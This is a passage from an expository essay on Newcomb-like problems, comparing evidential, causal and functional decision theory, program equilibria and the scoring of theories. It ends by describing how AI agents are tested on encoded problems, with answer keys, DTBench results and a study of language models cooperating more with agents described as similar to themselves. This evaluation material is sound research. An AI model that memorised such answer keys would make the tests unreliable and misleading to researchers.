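This reading makes FDT easy to run, but it assumes we already know which processes compute the same function as the agent, and nobody knows how to determine that. Suppose the predictor runs a program that is designed differently from the agent's but nearly always gives the same answer. The search will recommend one box if the programmer writes the prediction as a call to `policy()`, and two if they write it as a draw from a fixed distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators may differ in design and still count as computing the same function, but the programmer has to choose a definite line of code for each.

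### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published the criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which begins with a blackmail case. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and will never face such a threat again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay but sometimes gets it wrong. An FDT agent refuses to pay, for the same reason that updateless agents refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail. Schwarz replies that this victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed, and calls FDT's advice "insane", but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

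One commenter on the post objects that the cases in which FDT does worse can't occur, since a perfect blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent. Schwarz answers that the cases assume a fallible predictor, so they are rare for FDT agents but possible, and a theory should recommend something sensible in them.

In another case, Procreation, an agent must decide whether to have a child. Having one would make its life miserable, though still better than not existing. Its father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent might well not exist, so FDT recommends having one. A CDT agent with the same father declines and lives happily. A defender of FDT can reply that this CDT agent exists only because its father followed FDT, since a CDT father would have declined too. This does not answer Schwarz's complaint that the father's choice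 is not a consequence of the agent's own dispositions. FDT counts that choice only because the father ran the same function.

Schwarz also doubts that the theory's central supposition makes sense. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, anything would follow from supposing that the function had a different output. The revised probabilities might also be incoherent, because elementary arithmetic would keep probability 1 while implying that the supposition is false. And if the function returned a different act in one problem, it's unclear whether its answers to other problems should stay the same.

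Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, since matematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This answers only part of the worry, because being unsure whether a claim is true is different from supposing a claim one knows to be false. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility. In the common-cause program, this resembles setting the disposition, which also favours taking one box and requires no impossible suppositions.

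Schwarz would get the twins to cooperate by changing what they care about. If each values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6, mutual defection 2, and the mixed outcomes 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent cooperates. This solves a different problem from the one in the table, but the change is fair given Schwarz's aim, which is to explain how successful agents could cooperate without following FDT. It doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz accepts that such an agent would still take both boxes.

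### When the predictor runs the agent

The comments on Schwarz's post also quote a reply from the LessWrong forum. It argues that someone who is being blackmailed can't assume they are the real victim, because they may be the hypothetical one in the blackmailer's prediction. A program can represent this literally if the predictor runs the agent:

```
result ← agent()
prediction ← case result of
               both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
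               one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
choice ← agent()
```

Suppose the agent can't tell which of the two calls it is in, and cares only about the money the second call receives. Let c be its credence that it is in the first call. In the first call, returning `one` raises the chance that B2 is full from 1/5 to 4/5, which is worth $6. In the second, returning `both` adds $1. A CDT agent should therefore take only B2 if 6c > 1 − c, which simplifies to c > 1/7.

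So CDT can recommend taking one box without any logical causation, as long as the prediction is a simulation the agent can't distinguish from reality. A blackmailer who only judges character doesn't run such a simulation. Schwarz still holds that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it, and finds no convincing argument against this in the reply.

This program finishes because only the predictor runs a simulation. If the agent also ran the predictor to learn the forecast, the predictor would run the agent, which would run the predictor again, and so on without end.

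Game theorists have studied this regress in program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if only one does, it defects against the other player's program. As Caspar Oesterheld explains in *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, this solution is fragile because an extra space in one program makes both defect.

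These players can be ordinary causal decision theorists. Each program reads the other, so submitting a different program causes the opponent's program to act differently. Agents in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma lack this causal influence.

It would be sturdier to respond to what the opponent does than to how its code looks. The simplest attempt runs the opponent and copies its act:

```
copycat(opponent) = opponent(copycat)
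```

When two copycats meet, each call makes another call and neither ever returns an answer.

### Stopping with probability ε

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the copycat by having it sometimes cooperate without looking:

```
fair(opponent):
  stop ← ε yes + (1 − ε) no
  return case stop of
           yes ↦ cooperate
           no  ↦ opponent(fair)
```

When two of these programs meet, each call ends the chain with probability ε. The chance that the chain continues beyond n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of calls is

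Σ n · ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/ε.

With ε = 1/10, a player's chain of calls is 10 long on average and exceeds 50 in about one game in 200. The last call cooperates and every earlier call copies it, so both players always cooperate.

The same result follows from an equation for p, the probability that `fair` halts and cooperates against itself. The equation is p = ε + (1 − ε)p, and its only solution is p = 1. Without the ε, it becomes p = p, which is true for any value of p.

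Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the rounds take place inside the simulation, and the players act only once.

The value of ε can't be too large, or opponents will exploit the free cooperation. An opponent that cooperates with probability r meets cooperation with probability s = ε + (1 − ε)r, for an average payoff of

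3rs + 5(1 − r)s + (1 − r)(1 − s).

If ε is at most 1/3, the opponent's expected payoff is highest at r = 1, where it is 3. At ε = 0.4, an opponent that defects one time in six gets slightly more than 3, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5. A very small ε stays below the limit but leads to long running times, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions as a weakness of the method.

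The method breaks down with three players because a program that simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so the simulations multiply when ε is small. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many rounds deep it is, then passes its simulations a shortened sequence. This puts them in earlier rounds, so the process eventually stops. With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that are better for each player than the worst the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, programs based on simulation can't sustain every outcome that programs comparing source code can.

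### Proofs and oracles

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. A proof-based "Fair Bot" searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents two Fair Bots from falling into the same regress. The theorem is that if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

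Let P be the claim that Fair Bot cooperates with a copy of itself. If P is provable, Fair Bot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can derive this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a large enough length limit, as any real program must.

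How the program acts against a copy of itself depends on which act it tries to prove its opponent will take. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld points out that the same logic applies when cooperation and defection are swapped, so a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, will defect against itself.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the simulating program and several proof-based ones cooperate with one another if ε is small enough, even though they avoid the regress in different ways. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them. A practical advantage of simulation is that it works on opponents nobody understands. Cooper and colleagues observe that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

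A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the same oracle. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which makes a consistent set of answers possible. For two copycats, however, the equation p = p allows mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than the probability it expects from its opponent. Certain cooperation is the only consistent outcome for two NicerBots, but the program is not a best response to itself. NicerBot still cooperates with certainty against an opponent that defects with probability ε, so that opponent averages 3 + 2ε. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because any chance of defection by its opponent makes it less likely to cooperate.

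### Predictors that infer instead of simulating

A predictor without the agent's code has to infer the choice from clues, as people do. To represent this, one program can call another that performs its own inference:

```
infer(clue):
  d ← uniform{both, one}
  c ← case d of
        both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
        one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
  observe c = clue
  return the probability that d = one
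```

The main program draws the agent's disposition, which determines its choice. It then draws a clue that matches the disposition 4 times in 5 and passes the clue to `infer`, which returns either 4/5 or 1/5. The predictor forecasts `one` if this value is above 1/2, so the forecast always agrees with the clue and is right 4 times in 5. This gives the predictor in the common-cause program a way to make its forecast.

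Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, calls this arrangement nesting and illustrates it with poker. A player deciding whether to bluff models an opponent who is trying to infer the player's hand from the bet. A more sophisticated player models an opponent who models the player in return, and each further level of reasoning adds a layer of inference. Rainforth credits Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman with several examples of agents reasoning about one another this way. The layers end if the innermost player follows a simple rule without modelling anyone.

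Nesting relies on the same separate normalisation that gave the wrong answer in the Monty Hall problem. It failed there because the observation was evidence about the car and so had to affect the earlier draws. In the nested case, the observe statement inside `infer` is part of the predictor's reasoning and should not remove any runs of the main program. Without separate normalisation, the main program would give more weight to runs with clues that the predictor considers likely.

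For a program this small, a reader can calculate both layers exactly. Larger programs use random samples, and nesting then introduces a bias. Suppose the predictor estimates the probability from a single sample of `d`. The sample agrees with the clue 4 times in 5, so the forecast is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. EDT's values become $6.80 for taking only B2 and $4.20 for taking both boxes, instead of $8 and $3. Running the main program more times would estimate these values more precisely but wouldn't remove the bias. Taking more inner samples reduces it. With three samples and a majority vote, the accuracy rises to about 0.74, and it approaches 0.8 as the number of inner samples grows.

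Ordinary sampling errors cancel out in an average, but they may not after a nonlinear step such as the predictor's threshold. Normalisation is also nonlinear, because it divides by an estimated total. If the true total is 1/2 and the estimates are 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, the estimates average 1/2 but their reciprocals average 8/3 instead of 2. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that any scheme with imperfect inner estimates must be biased for some calculation. The proof uses the squared error of the inner estimate, which should be 0 but has a positive average if the estimate is sometimes wrong.

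For one layer of nesting, with N₀ outer samples and N₁ inner samples for each, Rainforth shows that the mean squared error is approximately

σ²/N₀ + δ²/N₁²,

where σ and δ are constants that depend on the problem. Increasing N₀ alone leaves the second term untouched. When Rainforth tested the probabilistic language Anglican on a simple nested program, its output differed substantially from a careful reference calculation, because by default it used only two inner samples however long the program ran. Rainforth's solution is to give later calls more inner samples than earlier ones, for example in proportion to the square root of the number of outer samples so far.

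A fixed number of inner samples is safe if the main program only multiplies a run's weight by an unbiased estimate of the inner program's validity, because the errors then average out. When the inner program has only a few possible inputs, a programmer can also avoid the bias by solving that program exactly for each one. The predictor above has two possible clues, so two exact calculations are enough.

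## Scoring the theories against each other

A program can show that EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and CDT takes two, but not which theory is better. Sjölander complains that such rankings are undefined, and cites Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, who hold, without formal argument, that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right while CDT gets them wrong. The complaint also applies to *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, which describes the smoking lesion as a problem where CDT "outperforms" EDT.

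The values the theories compute can't be used to score them. In the common-cause program, E[U | act] is $8 for taking only B2 and $3 for taking both boxes, while E[U | do(act)] is $5 and $6, respectively. EDT always wins on E[U | act] because it chooses the act that maximizes it, and CDT always wins on E[U | do(act)] for the same reason. Sjölander adds that both quantities are ratings of acts. Comparing theories requires working out what happens to people who follow them.

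### Making everyone follow one theory

Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a legislator or public official who could use education or regulation to get a whole population to follow one decision theory. The score of a theory d is the average utility that would result:

E[U | do(theory = d)].

The programmer computes it by giving the agent's theory its own variable, as in the smoking lesion program above, and replacing the line that sets that variable. In that program, everyone smokes under CDT, for an average of −499, and everyone abstains under EDT, for an average of −500. CDT therefore outperforms EDT there by 1, the value of the pleasure of smoking.

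Sjölander proves general results from two assumptions:

- Each agent has a correct model of whatever its theory tells it to calculate. An EDT agent knows the true E[U | act] and a CDT agent the true E[U | do(act)], but neither needs to know the other's quantity.
- The theory affects utility only through the act. This would fail if, for instance, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy whatever they did.

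Under the first assumption, all EDT agents choose the same act, and so do all CDT agents, because both theories use averages for the whole population. Adding the second assumption, Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as high as any theory that tells everyone to perform the same act, including EDT. This is because if everyone performs act a and the theory has no other effect, the score is E[U | do(a)], and CDT picks the act that maximizes it.

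A single act for everyone can still be a poor choice if people differ. Suppose smoking is better for 70 per cent of people and abstaining for the other 30 per cent, and each person gets utility 1 from the better option and 0 from the other. Under CDT everyone smokes, so it scores 0.7. Sjölander proposes "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises its own utility under an intervention instead of the population's average. It scores 1 here, and Sjölander proves that under the two assumptions no theory scores higher.

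The assumption of correct models is much more demanding for personal decision theory than for the others. A follower of the theory has to know exactly how each act would turn out for them, including the effects of luck. In Newcomb's problem, this means knowing whether B2 is full. Part of the theory's advantage therefore comes from better information, and a CDT agent that could condition on the same facts would choose the same acts.

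### When the predictor reads the theory

Newcomb's problem can break the second assumption. Sjölander's predictor may use background facts such as age, sex and education. It may also use signs of the theory the agent follows, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. The theory then affects the agent's winnings through the forecast as well as through the act. A simple version has two kinds of background, h and k:

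```
background ← uniform{h, k}
theory ← case background of
           h ↦ CDT
           k ↦ EDT
choice ← case theory of
           CDT ↦ both
           EDT ↦ one
prediction ← case theory of
               CDT ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
               EDT ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
```

Let s be the small prize and L the large one, and let b(d) be the probability that the predictor forecasts `both` when everyone follows theory d. CDT agents always collect s, and they also collect L when the forecast is wrong. EDT agents collect L when the forecast is right. The scores are

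CDT: s + L(1 − b(CDT)) and EDT: L(1 − b(EDT)).

Write Δ for b(CDT) − b(EDT), the effect on the forecast of switching everyone from EDT to CDT. The first score minus the second is s − LΔ, so CDT beats EDT exactly when

Δ < s/L.

With prizes of $1 and $10, the limit is 0.1. In the program above, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and CDT scores $3 and EDT scores $8.

Suppose the last statement reads `background` instead of `theory`, with h in place of CDT and k in place of EDT. A record of past players would look the same, and EDT would still recommend one box. But replacing the line for the theory no longer changes the forecast, so Δ is 0 and the scores are $6 for CDT and $5 for EDT. If the predictor reads the theory with probability m and the background otherwise, Δ is 0.6m, and EDT scores higher when m is above 1/6.

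EDT recommends one box when the forecast `both` is more common among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than s/L. That gap is a correlation, and it is 0.6 in both versions of the program. Whether EDT scores higher depends on how Δ compares with s/L. Δ is a causal effect, and it can't be determined from the record.

The measure is not fully neutral, because it intervenes on the theory. An evidentialist might prefer E[U | theory = d], which is $8 for EDT and $3 for CDT in both versions. Sjölander's measure suits an official who wants to know what a change in teaching would achieve, which is a different question from the one facing an agent already standing in front of the boxes.

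### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Several other measures are in use, and they disagree about the same game.

| Measure | Only B2 | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of past players | $8 | $3 |
| Winnings when B2 is full | $10 | $11 |
| Winnings when B2 is empty | $0 | $1 |
| Value of the policy beforehand, if the predictor reads it | $8 | $3 |
| Sjölander's measure, if the predictor reads the theory | $8 | $3 |
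| Sjölander's measure, if it reads only the background | $5 | $6 |

One-boxers appeal to the top row when they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe tells a contestant called Erica that taking both boxes would have made her $1,000 richer, and Erica replies with this question. *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

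David Lewis gave the best-known reply in *Why Aincha Rich*. He says two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The riches were "reserved for the irrational". Lewis follows Gibbard and Harper in concluding that if someone good at predicting behaviour richly rewards predicted irrationality, we should expect irrational people to do well.

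This explains how two-boxers can be rational and still poor, but it can't show that they are rational, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. The one-boxer's taunt is weak in the same way, because it assumes that past players' average winnings are the right measure, which two-boxers deny.

That average can be misleading in the impersonal version of the problem, where everyone gets the same forecast. Suppose there are two equally large towns. In one, 4/5 of people take only B2, so the predictor fills everyone's B2. In the other, only 1/5 do, so everyone's B2 is empty. Two-boxers leave with $1 more than their one-boxing neighbours in both towns. Pooling the towns still gives one-boxers an average of $8 and two-boxers $3, because most one-boxers live in the town with full boxes. Neal concludes that the taunt fails here because if anyone finds the large prize, everyone does. In the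 standard problem, the predictor sorts people individually, so one-boxers do better within a single town as well, and Lewis needs his further claim that the two groups faced different boxes.

Two-boxers use the slogan "You could have done better", because a one-boxer could have had another $1 whatever was in B2. Ahmed tries to rebut this argument with Newcomb insurance, a problem that Neal analyses at length. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, depending on the predictor's forecast, and the other box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the box, the player must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

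| Plan | Forecast "one box" | Forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, betting "right" is worth $5 on average once the player has chosen, so CDT and EDT both make that bet. But each plan that ends with that bet pays $50 less than another plan, whatever the forecast. So a CDT agent that decides one step at a time could also have done better, and Ahmed concludes that the slogan can't be a reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

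Neal replies that nobody could stage this game without simulating the players' thoughts. A CDT agent choosing a whole plan would keep changing its mind, because leaning towards either option, one box or both, makes the other look better. Its final choice would be effectively random, so no predictor working from ordinary facts about people could be right 80 per cent of the time. This reply depends on CDT agents choosing whole plans. Ahmed's stepwise agent, which foresees its own later bet, settles on a choice, though Neal doubts that a choice so dependent on first impressions would survive reflection.

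### Which problems are fair

Lewis's reply raises the question of whether doing badly on Newcomb's problem should count against a theory at all. Anyone can invent a game that pays $10 to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else, whatever they do, and losing that game doesn't count against CDT. An imaginary two-boxer in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* makes the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying it is not his fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions.

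One possible standard is that a game is fair if the payoffs depend only on what agents do or would do, and not on how they reach their decisions. The game that pays EDT's followers fails this test. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor treats all likely one-boxers alike, whether they follow EDT, FDT or no theory. Sjölander similarly assumes that two theories that recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts, in order to extend the result about Δ to other theories. Sjölander admits that this assumption could fail, for instance if followers of CDT were harder to predict than followers of personal decision theory. Newcomb's problem also fails the test if the predictor considers only an agent's field of study, since it then treats a one-boxing philosophy student like her two-boxing classmates.

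A two-boxer can ask for a stricter standard of fairness, under which both players are offered the same money and only their acts make a difference. This is close to Sjölander's assumption that the theory affects utility only through the act. Followers of CDT can't lose to followers of EDT in any contest that meets this standard, provided their models are correct, but Newcomb's problem doesn't meet it if the predictor reads the theory.

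Neither standard is neutral, because the strict one excludes the problems on which CDT earns less and the loose one includes them. The loose standard seems better for judging what kind of agent to be, since people and institutions respond to how they expect others to behave. An employer who hires people she expects to be honest isn't being unfair to the dishonest applicants. But like the argument from precommitment, this is about the agent's disposition and doesn't settle which act to choose.

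### Neal's answer: it depends on how the predictor works

Neal doesn't score theories. The August 2026 analysis covers what one person should do when the predictor's forecasting method is known, and two such methods lead to opposite answers.

A predictor could base its forecasts on categories such as birthplace, height and whether people have taken a philosophy course. Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. Forecasting the more common choice in each group would be right for about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. Forecasting one box for a random 14 per cent of the larger group would equalise these figures at 77 per cent. This is well above the 55 per cent above which EDT and CDT diverge with prizes of $1 and $10.

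There is slight evidence that such forecasts are possible. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers in earlier games. Of these players, 65 per cent took one box and the rest took both. The experimenters later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right for about 70 per cent of each group. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people.

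Neal would take both boxes against a predictor of this kind. In one example, a town is settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion and reading. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps using church lists or library records, but the player doesn't know which. Neal argues that a player who knew exactly how their choice was connected to the forecast would take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, the player should also take both without knowing the actual one.

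Ahmed rejected a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock. A player's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the player learns the connection. Ahmed says the situations before and after are different problems that may have different answers, and that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. That seems logically right. Neal's case rests on the hope that people who would smoke in the smoking lesion problem will apply the same intuition here.

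Neal's answer changes for a predictor that is almost never wrong. Accuracy of, say, 99.99 per cent would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. Neal assumes such a simulation would be conscious, so a player couldn't tell whether they were the person or the simulation. If the player wants the real person to get the money, CDT recommends taking one box, for the same reason as in the program where the predictor ran the agent. If the simulation isn't conscious, Neal would treat the case like prediction by category and take both boxes.

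If the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and forecasts the majority result, with prizes of $1 and $10, the best plan takes both boxes about 1.7 per cent of the time and gains just under a cent over always taking one. This follows from a general condition that Sjölander derives for theories that randomise. Let t be the chance of taking both boxes, b the chance of a forecast of `both`, and s and L the small and large prizes. If the best t lies strictly between 0 and 1, b must rise with t at a rate of s/L there. The condition also holds at t = 0.983, which gives the worst score, so the programmer has to check which solution is the maximum.

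Neal also uses these cases against FDT. A predictor that works from categories contains no model of the player's decision function. If an FDT agent therefore takes both boxes, it earns as little as a CDT agent. If it takes one box, it must treat the past players whose choices supplied the data as running the same function, which Neal finds extravagant. When the predictor simulates the player, a CDT agent already takes one box, so FDT isn't needed.

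### Where Neal and Sjölander differ

| What the predictor uses | Neal's advice | Higher score on Sjölander's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the theory can't affect, such as birthplace | both boxes | CDT |
| Signs of the theory, right 4 times in 5 | both boxes | EDT |
| A simulation the player can't tell from reality | only B2 | tie |

CDT and EDT tie in the bottom row because they now recommend the same act. Sjölander's inequality doesn't apply, since its derivation relies on CDT taking both boxes.

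In the middle row, Neal's advice and Sjölander's score favor opposite choices, but they are compatible because Sjölander's official acts before the predictor looks and Neal's player acts afterwards. A causal decision theorist could consistently vote to teach children to take one box, since the teaching would cause fuller boxes, and then take both boxes on their own turn.

Scoring is harder when the predictor learns from other people's choices. In the impersonal problem, one person who switches to taking only B2 loses $1 and changes nothing else. If an official persuaded the whole town to switch before the predictor surveyed it, everyone would get $10, whereas a town of two-boxers would get $1 each. In Sjölander's equations, each forecast depends only on the agent's own background and theory, and interactions between agents are left to future work. To score theories against this predictor,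 the programmer would have to add a line for the survey and decide whether the official acts before or after it.

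## Testing AI agents on encoded problems

Sjölander's score measures how a population would fare under a given theory. Testing an AI agent instead means determining which theory, if any, its choices fit. Encoded problems suit such tests because the program that defines each problem also produces the answer key.

### Building a test from a program

For Newcomb's problem, the tester can replace the numbers in the common-cause program with parameters for the accuracy p, the large prize L and the small prize s.

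```
newcomb(p, L, s):
  disposition ← uniform{both, one}
  choice ← disposition
  prediction ← case disposition of
                 both ↦ p both + (1 − p) one
                 one  ↦ (1 − p) both + p one
  payoff ← case (prediction, choice) of
             (both, both) ↦ s
             (one, both)  ↦ L + s
             (both, one)  ↦ 0
             (one, one)   ↦ L
  return payoff
```

Each theory's query then gives an answer key for any values of p, s and L. EDT takes only B2 when p exceeds 1/2 + s/(2L), and CDT always takes both boxes.

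Next, the tester writes a sentence for each line of the program. The line for the disposition might become "The predictor has studied how you make decisions", and the line for the prediction might become "Its forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, whichever choice an agent makes". The tester can create variants by changing the numbers, or keep the program the same and change the story. For example, the boxes could become two contracts and the predictor a credit agency.

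| Accuracy | Small prize | Large prize | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1 | $10 | only B2 | both |
| 52% | $1 | $10 | both | both |
| 95% | $8 | $10 | only B2 | both |
| 80% | $8 | $10 | both | both |

An agent that takes only B2 in all four rows does not follow EDT and may simply have learned that clever people take one box.

The tester runs each variant in a fresh conversation and asks for the choice in a fixed format. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so each variant needs many runs. If an agent takes only B2 in 7 runs out of 10, the standard error of that rate is about 14 percentage points, and with 100 runs at the same rate it falls to about 5.

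If an agent following either theory makes a mistake one time in ten on problems with two options, each answer on a problem where EDT and CDT disagree shifts the odds between them by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three answers favoring the same theory shift the odds by a factor of 729. Problems on which the theories agree don't change the odds, but they show whether the agent has understood the payoffs. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that misreads one story will probably misread its rewordings too, so ten rewordings provide much less evidence than ten different problems.

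### Problems that separate the theories

MacDermott and colleagues' six theories give only four distinct sets of answers to Newcomb's problem, Transparent Newcomb and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. EDT matches updateful FDT, and updateless EDT matches FDT. The smoking lesion problem separates both pairs, because the evidential theories recommend abstaining and the functional ones recommend smoking.

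| Problem | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | only B2: the three updateless theories | both: the three updateful theories |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | defect: the two causal theories | cooperate: the other four |
| Smoking lesion, no noticeable craving | abstain: the two evidential theories | smoke: the other four |

Each theory produces a different pattern of choices on these three problems, so the tester doesn't need the ordinary Newcomb's problem to tell the theories apart, though it is still useful as a cross-check. Three two-way choices allow eight patterns. In two of them the agent both defects and abstains, and no theory produces either. An agent that consistently does both is following some other rule or has misunderstood a problem.

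The smoking lesion is the weakest of the three, because the tickle defence may lead evidential agents to smoke, and critics doubt that the case without a tickle is coherent. XOR blackmail can distinguish EDT, which pays, from updateful FDT, which should refuse, but it can't distinguish updateless EDT from FDT, since both refuse. A tester who distrusts the smoking lesion should therefore report updateless EDT and FDT as a single group.

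Counterfactual mugging splits the theories the same way as Transparent Newcomb, with the updateless theories recommending payment. Testing an agent on both problems guards against mistaking it for updateless when it leaves the $1 behind for an irrelevant reason, such as not wanting to look greedy.

The thresholds offer a subtler test. With prizes of $1 and $10 and a predictor that is right 54 per cent of the time, an updateless agent should take both boxes when B2 is opaque, because that policy is worth $5.60 and taking only B2 is worth $5.40. When B2 is transparent, the agent should take only B2 if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, because that policy is worth $5.86 and always taking both is worth $5.60. An agent that had only memorised the usual answers would be unlikely to produce this combination.

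### What language models know and what they favour

Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the performance of AI models, the current version, DTBench, has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box.

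Testing capability separately from attitudes matters because a model that takes both boxes may favour CDT or may have misunderstood the problem. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. Cooper checked every answer independently. Confusion about what the theories recommend is therefore no longer a likely explanation for the strongest models' attitudes.

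The original work found that models with higher capability scores also tended to favour EDT over CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reproduces this finding on recent Claude models. Capability scores and the preference for EDT also rose when the models used more computation on each answer. This doesn't prove that better reasoning leads to EDT, because more capable models may also have memorised more of what people have written about these problems, including arguments for taking one box.

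The EDT score hides a further distinction. The answer key covers only EDT and CDT, but Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory in most of its transcripts at the highest effort setting. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

- In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's.
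- In 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

FDT fits 100 of the 102 choices, EDT at most 92, and CDT 10. Anthropic suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may be better described as a trend towards FDT.

That suggestion needs two qualifications. First, Mythos 5 itself judged what FDT recommends, since no expert had labelled the questions for that theory. Second, in Anthropic's example transcript, the model refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, but updateless EDT also recommends refusing. To distinguish updateless EDT from FDT, the question set would need problems like the smoking lesion, with an answer key for each theory.

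### Similarity and cooperation between models

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The model then gave a probability for each act. The researchers collected ten answers per setting.

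To derive an answer key, suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability b, and otherwise decides independently, cooperating with probability q. The expected payoff is 2b + 2q(1 − b) for cooperating and b + (1 + 2q)(1 − b) for defecting. The difference is 2b − 1, so an agent that treats its choice as evidence about the opponent's choice should cooperate when b is above 1/2, whatever q is. An agent that follows CDT should always defect.

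Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given similarity scores, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, as CDT recommends, while GPT-4o mixed the two acts throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits no theory, because its cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, then fell to zero at higher scores.

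Changing the payoffs gives stronger evidence than any single cooperation rate. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperated, the threshold fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 10 in the same way lowered it to 10 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, and it did not qualitatively change the models' choices. Gemini also switched more sharply at 50 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

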